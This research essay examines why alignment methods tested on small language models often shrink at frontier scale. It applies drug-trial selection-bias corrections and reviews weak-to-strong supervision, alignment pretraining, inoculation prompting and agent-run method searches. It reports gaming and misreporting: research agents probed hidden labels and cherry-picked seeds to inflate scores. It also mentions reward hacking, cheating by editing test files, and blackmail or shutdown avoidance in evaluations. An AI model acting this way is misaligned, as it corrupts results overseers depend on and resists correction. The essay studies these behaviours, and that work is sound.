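# Predicting whether an alignment method tested on small models will work at frontier scale

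## Why early results tend to overstate later ones

An alignment method is a training or oversight technique meant to make an AI model behave as its developers intend. It might change the training data, the training objective, or the supervision, meaning the people or other models that grade the model's answers. Researchers usually try a new method first on a small language model, one with a few billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) or fewer. The strongest models that companies build are much bigger. Somebody therefore has to judge from the small-model result whether the method is worth the cost of a trial on a large model, and that result usually overstates how well the method will work there.

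Drug developers have the same problem. A drug that looks good in a trial with a hundred patients often shows a smaller benefit when tested on several hundred more. Statisticians have a correction for this. How well it applies to alignment methods depends on why the results shrink, and there is more than one reason.

### Small models and frontier models

Small models are a sensible place to start because experiments on them are cheap. A researcher can train one many times, try variants, and discard most of them. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) is a typical case. Nine AI agents searched for better ways to train a strong model with a weak one as its teacher. The strong model had 4 billion parameters and the teacher had half a billion. Anthropic used them partly because they were small enough for fast experiments. The agents did 800 hours of research in total, and the search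 cost about $18,000. Both models also had open weights, so outsiders can download and retrain them to repeat the work.

Frontier scale means the size and training pipeline of the strongest models that AI companies build. A company typically trains a model on a huge body of text, then on examples of good answers, then by rewarding good performance on many kinds of task. A new alignment method has to work alongside all of this and keep its effect through any later training. In a small experiment, the method is often the only change the researcher makes to the model. A model that has already been through a company's safety training also starts out making fewer of the mistakes the method is supposed to prevent, which leaves less room for improvement.

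### Effects and chance error

The effect of a method is how much it improves a stated safety measure compared with the same model without it. Suppose a small model gives harmful answers to 30 of 100 test prompts, and a copy trained with the new method gives harmful answers to 20 of another 100. The estimated effect is 10 percentage points. The true effect is what the researcher would find with unlimited prompts, and it could easily be 5 points or 15.

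The standard error is how far chance alone typically moves an estimate from the true effect. In this example it is about 6 points, and with 1,000 prompts for each model it would fall to about 2. Both figures are probably too low, because they account only for chance variation from the prompts. Training also involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so two runs of the same recipe produce slightly different models.

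Researchers should also interpret a score in light of what other methods have achieved. If most methods of a certain kind gain between 0 and 8 points, a gain of 15 deserves some suspicion. A prior is this background knowledge written as a probability distribution, which describes how plausible each value of the true effect is before the new result comes in.

The terms "small study" and "large study" come from *Understanding and adjusting for the selection bias from a proof-of-concept study* by Qu, Du and colleagues (2020), who work on trial statistics at the drug company Eli Lilly. The small study is the first test of a drug, and the large study is the later, bigger test of the same drug. They chose these terms because the official names of trial stages mean different things in different diseases. The large study of a drug has more patients, so it is more precise. The large study of an alignment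 method uses a larger model, but it need not be more precise, because a company may be willing to pay for only one training run at that size.

### Ten equally good methods

Suppose a laboratory tests ten alignment methods on a small model. Each method has a true effect of 5 points, and each estimate has a standard error of 4 points. The scores might be 2, 9, 5, 1, 7, 4, 11, 3, 8 and 0. The laboratory writes up the method that scored 11, then tests it again on the same small model with fresh prompts and a fresh training run. The best guess for the new score is 5, because the method's true effect is still 5 and the other 6 points of the first score were luck.

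These numbers are typical. If the laboratory repeated the contest many times, the winning score would average about 11.2. With a standard error of 2 points instead of 4, the average would be about 8.1. Trying more methods increases the overstatement. With a hundred equally good methods and the original standard error of 4, the winner would score about 15 on average, three times its true effect.

When people pick results because they look good, those results are too high on average. Statisticians call this excess selection bias, and they call the drop on the second test regression to the mean. Regression also raises low scores, so the method that scored 0 would be expected to score 5 on a retest. But laboratories rarely retest methods that scored poorly, so they mostly see good results get worse.

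Real methods differ in quality, so the winner of a real contest is probably better than average as well as lucky, and a retest removes only the luck. The correction formula from drug trials estimates how much of a lead is due to luck.

A fixed threshold can also inflate early results, even without a contest between methods. Suppose the laboratory follows up any method that scores 10 points or more, and the true effect is again 5. With a standard error of 2, fewer than one method in a hundred reaches the threshold. With a standard error of 4, about one in ten does. Qu and colleagues explain, using a diabetes example, that a smaller trial is more likely to produce a promising result when the threshold is above the average true effect. The noisier test therefore produces more apparent successes, and each of them deserves less trust.

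Each of the ten estimates is unbiased in the textbook sense, meaning that if the laboratory tested any one method again and again, its scores would average out at the truth. But choosing among the estimates introduces bias. In *A chain as strong as its strongest link*, a short commentary on education research, Gelman (2023) points out that even a randomised trial gives an unbiased estimate only if researchers report all the results. He cites work on education trials in which published effects are too large, often by a factor of two or more. Researchers can also introduce this bias within a single project when they decide how to analyse the data and which summary to print. In alignment research, that might mean reporting the best of several saved versions of a model, or the benchmark on which the method did best.

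An inflated result also makes the next study likely to be too small, because someone who expects a large effect will think a modest study is enough to detect it. Gelman describes researchers who believe their studies have an 80% chance of detecting an effect when the real chance is more like 6%. The follow-up may therefore miss a real but smaller benefit, and readers may then conclude that the method does nothing.

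### A lupus drug in three trials

New drugs normally go through three phases of trials in people before a regulator decides whether to approve them. Phase 1 mostly tests safety, in a small number of people. Phase 2 tries the drug on up to a few hundred patients, to look for signs that it works and to find the right dose. Phase 3 is meant to settle whether it works, and usually takes between 300 and 3,000 patients. About 33% of drugs in phase 2 move on to phase 3, according to the health site MedShadow, and 25–30% of those in phase 3 get through it, according to the FDA, the American drug regulator. So fewer than one in ten of the drugs that enter phase 2 come out of phase 3. Some are dropped because of side effects or money, but disappointing results in the later trials are also a common reason.

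Qu and colleagues begin with anifrolumab, an antibody used against lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues. It blocks the receptor for type I interferons, immune signalling proteins that are overactive in most lupus patients. *Type I Interferons in Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* (Sim, Ong and colleagues, 2022) describes the drug's trials, from a safety trial in 30 healthy volunteers through a phase 2 trial called MUSE to two phase 3 trials, TULIP-1 and TULIP-2. The table below gives the share of patients who had responded after a year, as measured by SRI-4, a composite index of lupus activity. The standard errors are calculated from the response rates and group sizes.

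| Trial | Patients (300 mg dose / placebo) | Responders (drug / placebo) | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE (phase 2) | 99 / 102 | 62.6% / 40.2% | +22.4 points | 6.9 |
| TULIP-1 (phase 3) | 180 / 184 | 36.2% / 40.4% | −4.2 points | 5.1 |
| TULIP-2 (phase 3) | 180 / 182 | 55.5% / 37.3% | +18.2 points | 5.2 |

The average benefit in the two phase 3 trials was 7 points, less than a third of what phase 2 had suggested. Qu and colleagues write that no clear difference in design or population could explain such a sharp contrast, and they cite the case as a reason to take selection bias seriously.

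Selection probably played a part. The main outcome in MUSE combined a response at 24 weeks with a cut in steroid use, and the drug was ahead by 16.7 points. The 22.4-point lead was on a secondary outcome, SRI-4 at one year, which became the main outcome of TULIP-1. Choosing the measure with the larger effect is a mild version of choosing the best of ten methods.

But luck in phase 2 can't be the whole explanation, because the two phase 3 results also differ, by 22.4 points. That is about three times the standard error of the difference, and nobody had picked either trial for its result. Sim and colleagues describe a likely cause. TULIP-1 had a rule that, contrary to the protocol's intent, counted patients as non-responders if they started taking common anti-inflammatory painkillers. When the investigators relaxed the rules and reanalyzed the data, the response rates were 46.9% on the drug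 and 43.0% on placebo. The trial still missed its main outcome, but the drug was now slightly ahead of placebo instead of slightly behind. The investigators learned this in time to apply the relaxed rules to TULIP-2 as well. That leaves a gap of about 14 points between the trials, roughly two standard errors, which chance could plausibly produce.

The pattern is clearer on another index, BICLA. In MUSE the drug led placebo by 27.8 points. Its lead was about 16 points in TULIP-1 under the relaxed rules, 16.3 points in TULIP-2, and 15.5 points at the interim analysis of *Efficacy and Safety of Subcutaneous Anifrolumab in Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*, a later phase 3 trial of a version injected under the skin. MUSE had about 100 patients in each group, and a drop of this size is what one would expect if the drug works and the first trial was somewhat lucky. A treatment can still be worth having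 even if its early result was overstated, and the FDA approved anifrolumab in 2021.

### Three reasons for a smaller later result

One reason is that people pick early results partly because chance pushed them up, and the same luck is unlikely to recur. Results would therefore tend to drop even if the researcher retested the method on the same small model.

The true effect may also change with model size. The anifrolumab trials had no real counterpart to this, since they all tested the same molecule on the same disease. A larger language model is more like a new kind of patient than a bigger group of the same patients. Suppose a method prevents a third of harmful answers in both a small model and a large one. If the small model gives harmful answers 30% of the time, the method lowers that rate by 10 percentage points. If the large model does so 6% of the time, the reduction is only 2 points.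 The effect can also grow with model size. A method that relies on the model reasoning about written rules might do nothing for a model too weak to follow them but help a stronger one a good deal.

The larger test may also measure something else or use a different pipeline. The painkiller rule in TULIP-1 was one such difference. Qu and colleagues mention cancer drugs, where the early trial often measures how long patients live without the disease getting worse and the later trial measures how long they live overall. An alignment researcher might count a small model's harmful answers to single questions, while a company trying the method on a large model cares about how that model behaves over hours of work with access to a computer.

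These three causes can act together, and a single disappointing result can't show which were responsible. Anthropic tried the best method from its small-model search in the production training of Claude Sonnet 4 and found no statistically significant improvement. Any of the three could have been responsible.

The drug-trial correction adjusts only for luck. Qu and colleagues explicitly assume that the small and large studies differ only in the number of patients, and they advise anyone facing other differences to model those separately before applying the correction. A drug company can bring this assumption closer to true by designing its phase 2 trial to resemble phase 3. Alignment researchers have less room to do that, because the purpose of the large study is to test the method on a different model.

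## What happened when alignment methods were tested on larger models

Researchers often publish tests of alignment methods on small models, but they rarely publish follow-up tests of the same methods on much larger ones. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 come close to this sequence, one of which covers ten methods. The effect vanished in one case, mostly faded in another, and seems to have held in the other two. In every case, something besides model size also changed between the tests, so the details of each case are more informative than the totals.

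### A weak teacher and a strong student

The clearest case of a vanishing effect is the nine Claude agents' search for better ways to train a strong model with a weak teacher, which ended in the disappointing trial on Claude Sonnet 4. This training, called weak-to-strong supervision, imitates a situation AI companies expect to face, where people must supervise models that know more than they do. The weak model plays the role of the people and labels a set of examples, getting some wrong. The strong model learns from those labels, and the researchers measure how much better than its teacher it can become.

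The fullest account is by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Each example in their main dataset was a pair of chatbot answers, and the label recorded which one people preferred. They measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

"Teacher" is the weak model's score, "student" is the strong model's score after learning from the weak model's labels, and "ceiling" is the strong model's score after learning from correct labels. If the teacher score is 60%, the student score is 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than the weak one.

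Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, so their student did almost as well as one trained on correct labels.

That figure is probably too high. The agents could submit unlimited predictions and see the PGR each time, on the same test data that produced the final score. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model with many random seeds, kept the best one, and used it to train the next generation. Agents also worked out the correct labels for some doubtful examples by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score rose. Anthropic disqualified the entries in which it caught agents gaming the set-up, but picking the best result after unlimited checks against one test set inflates the score even without gaming.

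In a fairer test, the researchers applied two of the best methods to kinds of data the agents had not optimised for, using the same pair of models. They allowed themselves to retune the settings but not to change the methods. The top method reached a PGR of 0.94 on judging mathematical solutions and 0.47 on judging code, which was still about double the human-tuned methods' score. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. It relied heavily on the strong model's judgement before training, which Wen and colleagues point out was much weaker for code.

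Researchers then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training infrastructure and a dataset of helpfulness preferences. Their best configuration improved the score on held-out data by 0.5 points, which is within the noise, and a typical configuration presumably did no better. The 0.5-point gain can't be converted into a PGR without the teacher's score and the ceiling for Sonnet 4.

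The two published accounts differ on which method this was. Anthropic's announcement describes it as the agents' most effective method, which would be the one with a PGR of 0.97. Wen and colleagues identify it as "EM posterior", which had a PGR of 0.78, and call it one of the top performers. Their account is probably correct, since they also explain how that method went wrong on Sonnet 4. Using this case as data requires choosing between the two PGR values.

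EM posterior corrects the teacher's labels before the student trains on them. It first prompts the untrained strong model to choose the better of two answers, using several phrasings and both orders, and records how strongly the model prefers one. It then estimates how often the teacher errs on different types of examples. It combines the teacher's label with the strong model's preference using Bayes' rule, which gives unreliable labels less weight. The student trains on the corrected labels, and its predictions are then used in another round of corrections.

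On Sonnet 4, the trouble began at the first step, when Wen and colleagues made the base model answer "A" or "B" in a single token (a word or piece of a word). Its preferences were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect they asked in the wrong way. Letting the model reason before answering might have produced stronger preferences, but they did not try it.

If their diagnosis is right, the main problem was that the method's true effect was different in the new setting, not that the small study got lucky. The larger size was not necessarily the cause, because the dataset and training pipeline also changed, and a bigger model should, if anything, be better at judging which answers are helpful. Luck may still have contributed. Wen and colleagues report results on mathematics and code for only two methods, and it is not clear that EM posterior was one of them, so the 0.78 may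 never have been independently checked.

Tests on small models can also miss methods that would do well on large ones. The agents' attempts to use reinforcement learning and in-context learning (where a model learns from examples in its prompt) mostly failed because the 4-billion-parameter model was not capable enough. Wen and colleagues think these approaches might work on better models, but a laboratory that scales up only the methods that succeed on small models would not test them there.

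### Documents about well-behaved AI

The internet contains many stories and articles in which AI systems deceive people or seize power. A language model trained on them might act like the AIs they describe when it is told that it is an AI assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Alignment Pretraining* and tried to use it to make models behave better. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. About 1% of one model's training text consisted of synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well.

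Their test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering one aligned and one misaligned action. The misaligned action was always tempting, for example because it would let the AI avoid a shutdown. Articles and blog posts about AI safety were the source of 2,671 questions, and the researchers wrote documents to match these. The other 1,503 came from textbook material and had no matching documents.

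On the article questions, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the model with the extra documents 9% of the time. On the textbook questions the rate fell from 40% to 6%, so the model had learned something more general than the right answers to particular situations. Documents about badly behaved AI had a much smaller effect, raising the rate from 45% to 51% on the article questions and making no difference on the textbook ones.

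Tice and colleagues then gave every model the same post-training, on example answers and on pairs of better and worse answers. With a standing instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the article questions, against 9% for the model with the extra documents. The benefit had shrunk from 36 percentage points to 25. Adding the documents only in a short final stage of base-model training worked nearly as well as including them throughout, with misaligned rates after post-training of 15.2% and 13.2% respectively.

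This last result meant that a company could try the method cheaply, starting from a model it already had. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes such a trial from March 2026, on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. Midtraining comes between the main pretraining and the later training that turns a model into an assistant. OpenAI's researchers trained one copy of the model on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AI, or roughly 340 million tokens. They trained a second copy on documents about misaligned AI and gave a third neither set. They then trained all three to reason, partly through reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding. The researchers left out safety training so that it could not mask the documents' influence.

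On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but their scores were closer together than those of the 6.9-billion-parameter models. The gaps were even smaller on the textbook questions. The researchers also ran seven tests of chat behaviour, including deception and harmful advice. The copies trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same on five of them. On the other two, the aligned copy did better on a test of whether a model will blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, and the misaligned copy did better on a test of concern for human well-being. The three copies did not differ significantly on average in agentic tests, where the model carries out a task and has chances to cheat or falsify records.

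OpenAI presents these as negative results. They count against the theory behind the method, because if stories about good AIs make a model good, stories about bad AIs should make it worse. But the copy trained on aligned documents matched or beat the copy given no documents on every chat test, and was well ahead on two. OpenAI's researchers suggest that documents of either kind make alignment a more prominent topic for the model, which might then learn good behaviour faster during reinforcement learning. A company might want that benefit whatever the mechanism. However, the aligned documents gave no benefit on the agentic tests, which are closer to how companies now use their models.

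OpenAI's researchers mention that 340 million tokens might be too few, and that documents added earlier might have a more lasting effect. The 6.9-billion-parameter models give only weak support to either idea, since adding 500 million tokens at the end of training worked nearly as well as spreading more than 5 billion throughout. Reinforcement learning is a more likely explanation. Tice and colleagues used none, and the effect of the misaligned documents tended to disappear as the reasoning training went on. OpenAI's models also had less room to improve, because all three copies chose the aligned action much more often than the small models had.

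A harder problem for the comparison is that the small study never measured chat or agentic behaviour. Tice and colleagues used multiple-choice questions because their models were not capable enough for long tasks with tools. Perhaps the documents would not have improved a small model's behaviour in realistic situations either, in which case no effect was lost at the larger scale. Multiple-choice questions are the only measure common to both studies, and on those the effect shrank but did not disappear.

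Geodesic Research, the organisation behind the original study, now plans to run its midtraining experiments on larger open models, which may resolve some of this uncertainty. It also mentions related work at Anthropic, *Teaching Claude Why*, but says Anthropic has not described it in enough detail for others to replicate.

### Ten methods on slightly larger models

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), in which teams of Claude agents tried to fix ten common failures, one at a time, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU, looked at the score and tried again. They were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model, and a method did not count if it clearly damaged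 the model's general abilities.

The score was the closed fraction, which is the share of the distance to a perfect score that a method covers:

closed fraction = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

If a model gives honest answers 60% of the time before training and 80% afterwards, the closed fraction is 0.5. The closed fraction resembles PGR, but its ceiling is a perfect score rather than the score the same model can reach with correct labels. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the closed fractions, so a method that left any one benchmark where it started would score zero.

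The table shows how much of the gap the best method closed on the small model and which larger model the researchers then tried it on.

| Failure | Gap closed on small model | Small model | Larger model | Size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (gaming a stand-in for the real goal) | 96% | Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B | 2 |
| Deception | 82% | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B | 4.5 |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B | 2 |
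| Jailbreaks (giving in to disguised harmful requests) | 67% | Phi 3.8B | Olmo 7B | 1.8 |
| Social bias | 60% | Olmo 7B | Phi 14B | 2 |
| Privacy violation | 57% | Phi 3.8B | Phi 14B | 3.7 |
| Power seeking | 41% | Llama 3B | Phi 14B | 4.7 |
| Hallucination | 40% | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | 2.7 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Olmo 7B | Phi 14B | 2 |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user against the facts) | 26% | Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B | 2 |

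Chen and colleagues tested the larger models on another benchmark for each failure, one the agents had never seen. They report that the gain carried over in all ten cases. The methods also worked on the larger models when tested with Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents awkward situations for another and grades its behavior. In four of the ten cases, the larger model came from a different developer than the smaller one.

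The study supports the claim that the methods still helped on models two to five times larger, but it doesn't show how much of the effect remained. The percentages in the table are little help in estimating the gains on the larger models, because they come from the benchmarks on which the agents spent up to two days trying to raise scores, and each is the best of between 44 and 221 attempts. The researchers tested the larger models on a different benchmark, and the published chart of those scores has no numbers on its bars. They had also used that benchmark to choose among the leading methods on the small model, which would inflate the small model's results in a comparison.

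Further experiments by Chen and colleagues show how much results can depend on the measure, even when the model stays the same. In one, a team of agents optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark, and their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two related benchmarks that the agents had not optimised, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. In another, the researchers ran Petri audits on methods from different places on the leaderboard. On Petri's scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5 for deception, a middling method scored 5.4 and the winning method scored 5.7. The winning method no longer beat the middling one, though most of the benefit of training remained. The researchers audited only four methods for each of two failures, and they treat the pattern as a question for later work.

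Several features of the study made success more likely than on Sonnet 4. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, well below frontier scale. The new training always came last, so no later stage could undo it. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They had also picked small models with plenty of room to improve. About three quarters of the methods the agents proposed build training data partly from the model's own answers, so those methods adapt to the model being trained. EM posterior also used the model's own judgement, but on Sonnet 4 that judgement provided little useful information.

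The same study also reports a search run directly on a frontier-scale model. A Claude Sonnet 5 agent worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, saved before most of its alignment training. According to Anthropic, the agent tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours, and the best one closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score. The released Opus 4.8, with all of its alignment training, closed 72%. Nobody checked whether a method that had worked on a small model also worked on Opus, so there is no small-model result to compare with the 65%. The same is true of two further searches that Chen and colleagues ran on open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters.

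Researchers need to predict from small models because searching directly on a large one takes so much compute. The searches on the two open models each used twelve agents for a week, with eight high-end GPUs per agent. In the main experiments, a method needed one GPU for half an hour.

### Asking for bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting is the only method in this group that began in research papers and was later used to train released frontier models. It is used when training data teaches something useful and something harmful at once. For example, a model trained on programs that pass their tests by cheating learns to program, but it also learns to cheat. Developers add an instruction to cheat to each training example, then leave it out when people use the model. The model can then learn to associate cheating with the instruction, which makes it less likely to cheat when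 nobody has asked it to.

Two groups published the idea in October 2025, under the same title. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) worked mostly with models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They tested the idea on cheating in code, flattery in mathematics lessons, toxic replies to online posts and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. The right instruction reduced the unwanted behaviour in all four settings without much loss of the useful skill. The wording could matter a great deal. An instruction to "behave as if" the user's answer was correct reduced flattery much more than one to "respond as if" it was.

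In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) ran their main experiments on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and repeated some of them on smaller open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They mainly studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in general. Adding the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples prevented most of it. Unlike the other methods covered here, this one had some support from experiments on a large commercial model from the beginning.

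Both groups used supervised training, where the model imitates example answers. Frontier companies also rely on reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own answers and is rewarded for good ones. Wichers and colleagues left that for future work. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) summarises the later work. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues tried the technique against reward hacking in production reinforcement learning. Anthropic has since used it on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to its risk reports.

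Inoculation is the best example of a method that reached frontier scale and stayed in use, but the outcome being studied changed along the way. Wichers and colleagues wanted the model to cheat less. MacDiarmid and colleagues, as summarised in *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, found that inoculation can stop reward hacking from turning into wider misalignment. That is closer to what Tan and colleagues had measured, and a model could improve in this respect while cheating as often as before. The decision to use the technique in later models suggests that people at Anthropic found it worthwhile, but it doesn't establish how well the technique worked.

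The production result might lead one to expect that inoculation works in reinforcement learning generally. Results on small models are mixed.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that inoculation clearly worked on arithmetic puzzles that a model can cheat on by editing the test file. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters cheated nearly every time with the training instruction and almost never without it. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a worse result for a 4-billion-parameter model on harder programming problems. After inoculation, the model still cheated 23% to 45% of the time, depending on its test instructions, and results varied a lot between runs. The experiments used different tasks and wording, so the difference in results may have nothing to do with model size.

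One of the technique's inventors has tested it on more realistic cheating. In the early experiments the bad code was crude and often just returned the answer the test expected. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* describes training on subtler examples, in which the model makes a lazy attempt at a proper solution and hides the cheat in its error handling. With these examples, simple instructions such as "please reward hack whenever you can" made little difference to the most worrying behaviour. The only instruction that worked was long and detailed, and closely followed the prompt that had generated the examples. The author's best guess is that a short instruction doesn't specify precisely enough which behaviour it is meant to excuse.

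The results were similar on a model with 32 billion parameters and on Kimi-K2, which has about a trillion. Here, making the task more realistic worsened the results, and using a larger model did not improve them. A researcher who moved directly from the crude examples on a small model to the realistic ones on a large model could easily have blamed the model's size.

A related method gives another reason not to assume that results change steadily with model size. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) had good results at 120 billion parameters but could not reliably reproduce them at 30 or 550 billion in the same model family. They suspect the training settings are the cause.

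### How few comparisons there are

These cases cover thirteen methods, ten of them from a single study. Two of that study's three authors also worked on the weak-to-strong search. Only three of the thirteen methods have a published test inside a frontier company's own training pipeline. There may be other examples, and companies have probably run many more such tests than they have publicly described.

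| Method | Size ratio | Effect on small model | Effect on larger model | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong label correction | Undisclosed (4B to Claude Sonnet 4) | PGR of 0.78, or 0.97 according to Anthropic's announcement | +0.5 points, within noise | Dataset, training pipeline, unit of measurement |
| Documents about aligned AI | Undisclosed (6.9B to o4-mini size) | Misaligned choices down from 45% to 9%, or from 34% to 9% after post-training | Smaller difference on the same questions, nothing consistent on chat or agentic tests | Reinforcement learning added, safety training left out, fewer documents, new tests |
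| Ten methods found by Claude agents | 1.8 to 4.7 | 26% to 96% of the gap closed | Gain carried over in all ten cases | A different benchmark, and in four cases a different model family |
| Inoculation prompting | Undisclosed (mostly 2B–8B to Claude models) | Less unwanted behaviour in four settings | Less spread from reward hacking to wider misalignment, later used in released models | Reinforcement learning, production tasks, a different outcome |

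The methods were selected for a second test in different ways. Wen and colleagues chose one of the top performers from a long search, where luck inflates results most. OpenAI's researchers followed up a striking result from another group that was easy to test on a model they already had, and they published the outcome even though it disappointed them. Chen and colleagues tested the selected method for each of their ten failures on a larger model, so none of the ten dropped out between tests. Outsiders know how inoculation prompting performs at frontier scale partly because Anthropic kept using it. If it had failed in an early production run, they might never have heard about it.

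This record provides little data for the drug-trial correction, which needs early and late results on the same scale, with a standard error for each. Of the three tests at frontier companies, only OpenAI's rerun of the multiple-choice questions used the same measure as the small study.

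## How drug developers correct a promising early trial

Qu and colleagues correct an early result by comparing it with how well similar drugs have worked. Their method needs the early result, its standard error, and an estimate of how much the true effects of comparable drugs vary. It usually predicts a weaker effect in the next trial than the early result showed.

### The model

Imagine all the compounds that drug companies have tried against one disease, including the ones that failed. This is the portfolio. Each compound has a true effect, θ (theta). Some compounds do nothing and a few work very well. Qu and colleagues assume that the true effects follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean η (eta) and variance σ² (sigma squared):

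θ ~ N(η, σ²)

This is the effect distribution. Its mean, η, is the average true effect in the portfolio. Its standard deviation, σ, measures how much the compounds' true effects vary. About two thirds of the compounds have a true effect within σ of the average.

A company tests one of these compounds in a small study and, if the result looks good, in a large one. Each result is the true effect plus a chance error:

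small-study result ~ N(θ, σ_S²)

large-study result ~ N(θ, σ_L²)

Here σ_S and σ_L are the standard errors of the two studies, and σ_S is normally the larger.

The model also assumes that both studies give unbiased estimates of θ. A small study in patients who respond unusually well would break this assumption.

The last assumption is that the errors in the two studies are independent once the true effect is fixed. If the small study overestimated the effect by 10 points, the company can't use that error to predict the error in the large study. This assumption is reasonable when the studies enrol different patients, but it would fail if the company counted the small study's patients again in the large one. Across the portfolio, the two results are still correlated because a good compound tends to do well in both studies. Without that correlation, the small study would be useless for predicting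 the large one.

Qu and colleagues write the model for outcomes where a lower number is better, such as blood sugar, but the same formulas apply to response rates, where a higher number is better.

### The adjusted estimate

The correction follows from how the two results vary across the portfolio. Both have mean η. Small-study results vary because compounds differ and because of chance, so their variance is σ² + σ_S². The two studies of a compound share only its true effect, so the covariance between their results is σ².

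When two quantities follow a joint normal distribution, the expected value of one is a straight-line function of the other. The slope of the line is their covariance divided by the variance of the known quantity. If the small study gave a result s, the expected result of the large study is therefore

adjusted estimate = η + σ²/(σ² + σ_S²) × (s − η)

The fraction in the middle is the share of the variation in early results that comes from real differences between compounds. If it is 0.7, the company should expect the compound to keep 70% of its lead over the average and attribute the other 30% to luck. The fraction is close to 1 when the small study is precise, and close to 0 when the study is noisy or the compounds are very similar. In the earlier example, the ten alignment methods were equally good, so σ was zero and the formula correctly gives 5 points for every method, including the winner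 that scored 11.

The discount is the difference between the early result and the adjusted estimate:

discount = σ_S²/(σ² + σ_S²) × (s − η)

The discount is larger when the early result is further above the average and when the small study is noisier. For a compound that did worse than average, the discount is negative, so the formula raises the estimate.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The effect distribution is the prior, and updating it with the small-study result gives the posterior distribution of the true effect, which is also normal. Its mean is a weighted average of s and η, with weights 1/σ_S² and 1/σ², and can be rearranged into the formula above.

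Qu and colleagues show that this agreement doesn't depend on normal distributions. Suppose the company somehow knew the true effect. Its best prediction for the large study would then be θ, since the large study is unbiased, and the small-study result would add nothing, since the errors are independent. In reality the company doesn't know θ. The best it can do is to average over the values of θ that are still plausible after the small study, and that average is the posterior mean. In symbols, with S and L for the two results:

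E(L | S) = E( E(L | θ) | S ) = E(θ | S)

The posterior mean predicts a large study's result using only the effect distribution, which a researcher can estimate from small studies alone. Regression would require many compounds that have been through both small and large studies. The posterior mean is therefore useful for alignment methods, since so few have comparable results at both scales.

### An arthritis drug as an example

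Qu and colleagues estimated an effect distribution for rheumatoid arthritis drugs, where the effect is the difference in response rate between drug and placebo. They found a mean of 0.244 and a standard deviation of 0.14, so the average drug raised the response rate by about 24 percentage points.

Suppose that in a phase 2 trial, 75% of patients respond to a new drug and 25% respond to placebo, so the observed effect is 0.50. With about 40 patients in each group, the standard error is about 0.10, and the fraction in the formula is 0.0196/(0.0196 + 0.01), or 0.66. The observed effect is 0.256 above the average of 0.244, and we would expect about 66% of that difference, or 0.17, to remain. Adding this to the average gives an adjusted estimate of 0.41.

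With about 150 patients in each group, the standard error would be 0.05, the fraction would rise to 0.89, and the adjusted estimate would rise to 0.47. The adjustment therefore lowers the same early result by 9 points if it comes from the smaller trial, but by only 3 points if it comes from the larger one.

These differences affect how big the next trial should be, because the number of patients needed to detect an effect is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the effect. A company that plans for 0.41 instead of 0.50 needs nearly 50% more patients for the same chance of success.

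### How far the large study may miss the prediction

The adjusted estimate is an average over many possible outcomes. The model also gives the variance of the large-study result around it:

variance = σ_L² + σ²σ_S²/(σ² + σ_S²)

The σ_L² term is the large study's chance error, and the other term is the uncertainty about the true effect after the small study. A company can reduce σ_L² by enrolling more patients in the large study, but it can reduce the other uncertainty before the large study only by running a better small study.

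In the arthritis example, a phase 3 trial with 250 patients in each group would have a standard error of about 0.04. After the noisier phase 2 trial, the predicted phase 3 result has a standard deviation of 0.09, so 95% of outcomes should lie between 0.24 and 0.59. After the more precise phase 2 trial, the range is 0.35 to 0.59.

The company may care most about whether the large study will reach some target, such as an effect of at least 0.40, which it might need to compete with existing drugs. The chance of seeing an effect at least that large in phase 3 is about 56% after the noisier trial and 87% after the more precise one. Qu and colleagues do a similar calculation for a diabetes drug. For the same early result, the chance that the large study succeeds falls by 20–30% as the standard error of the small study rises from 0.18 to 0.45.

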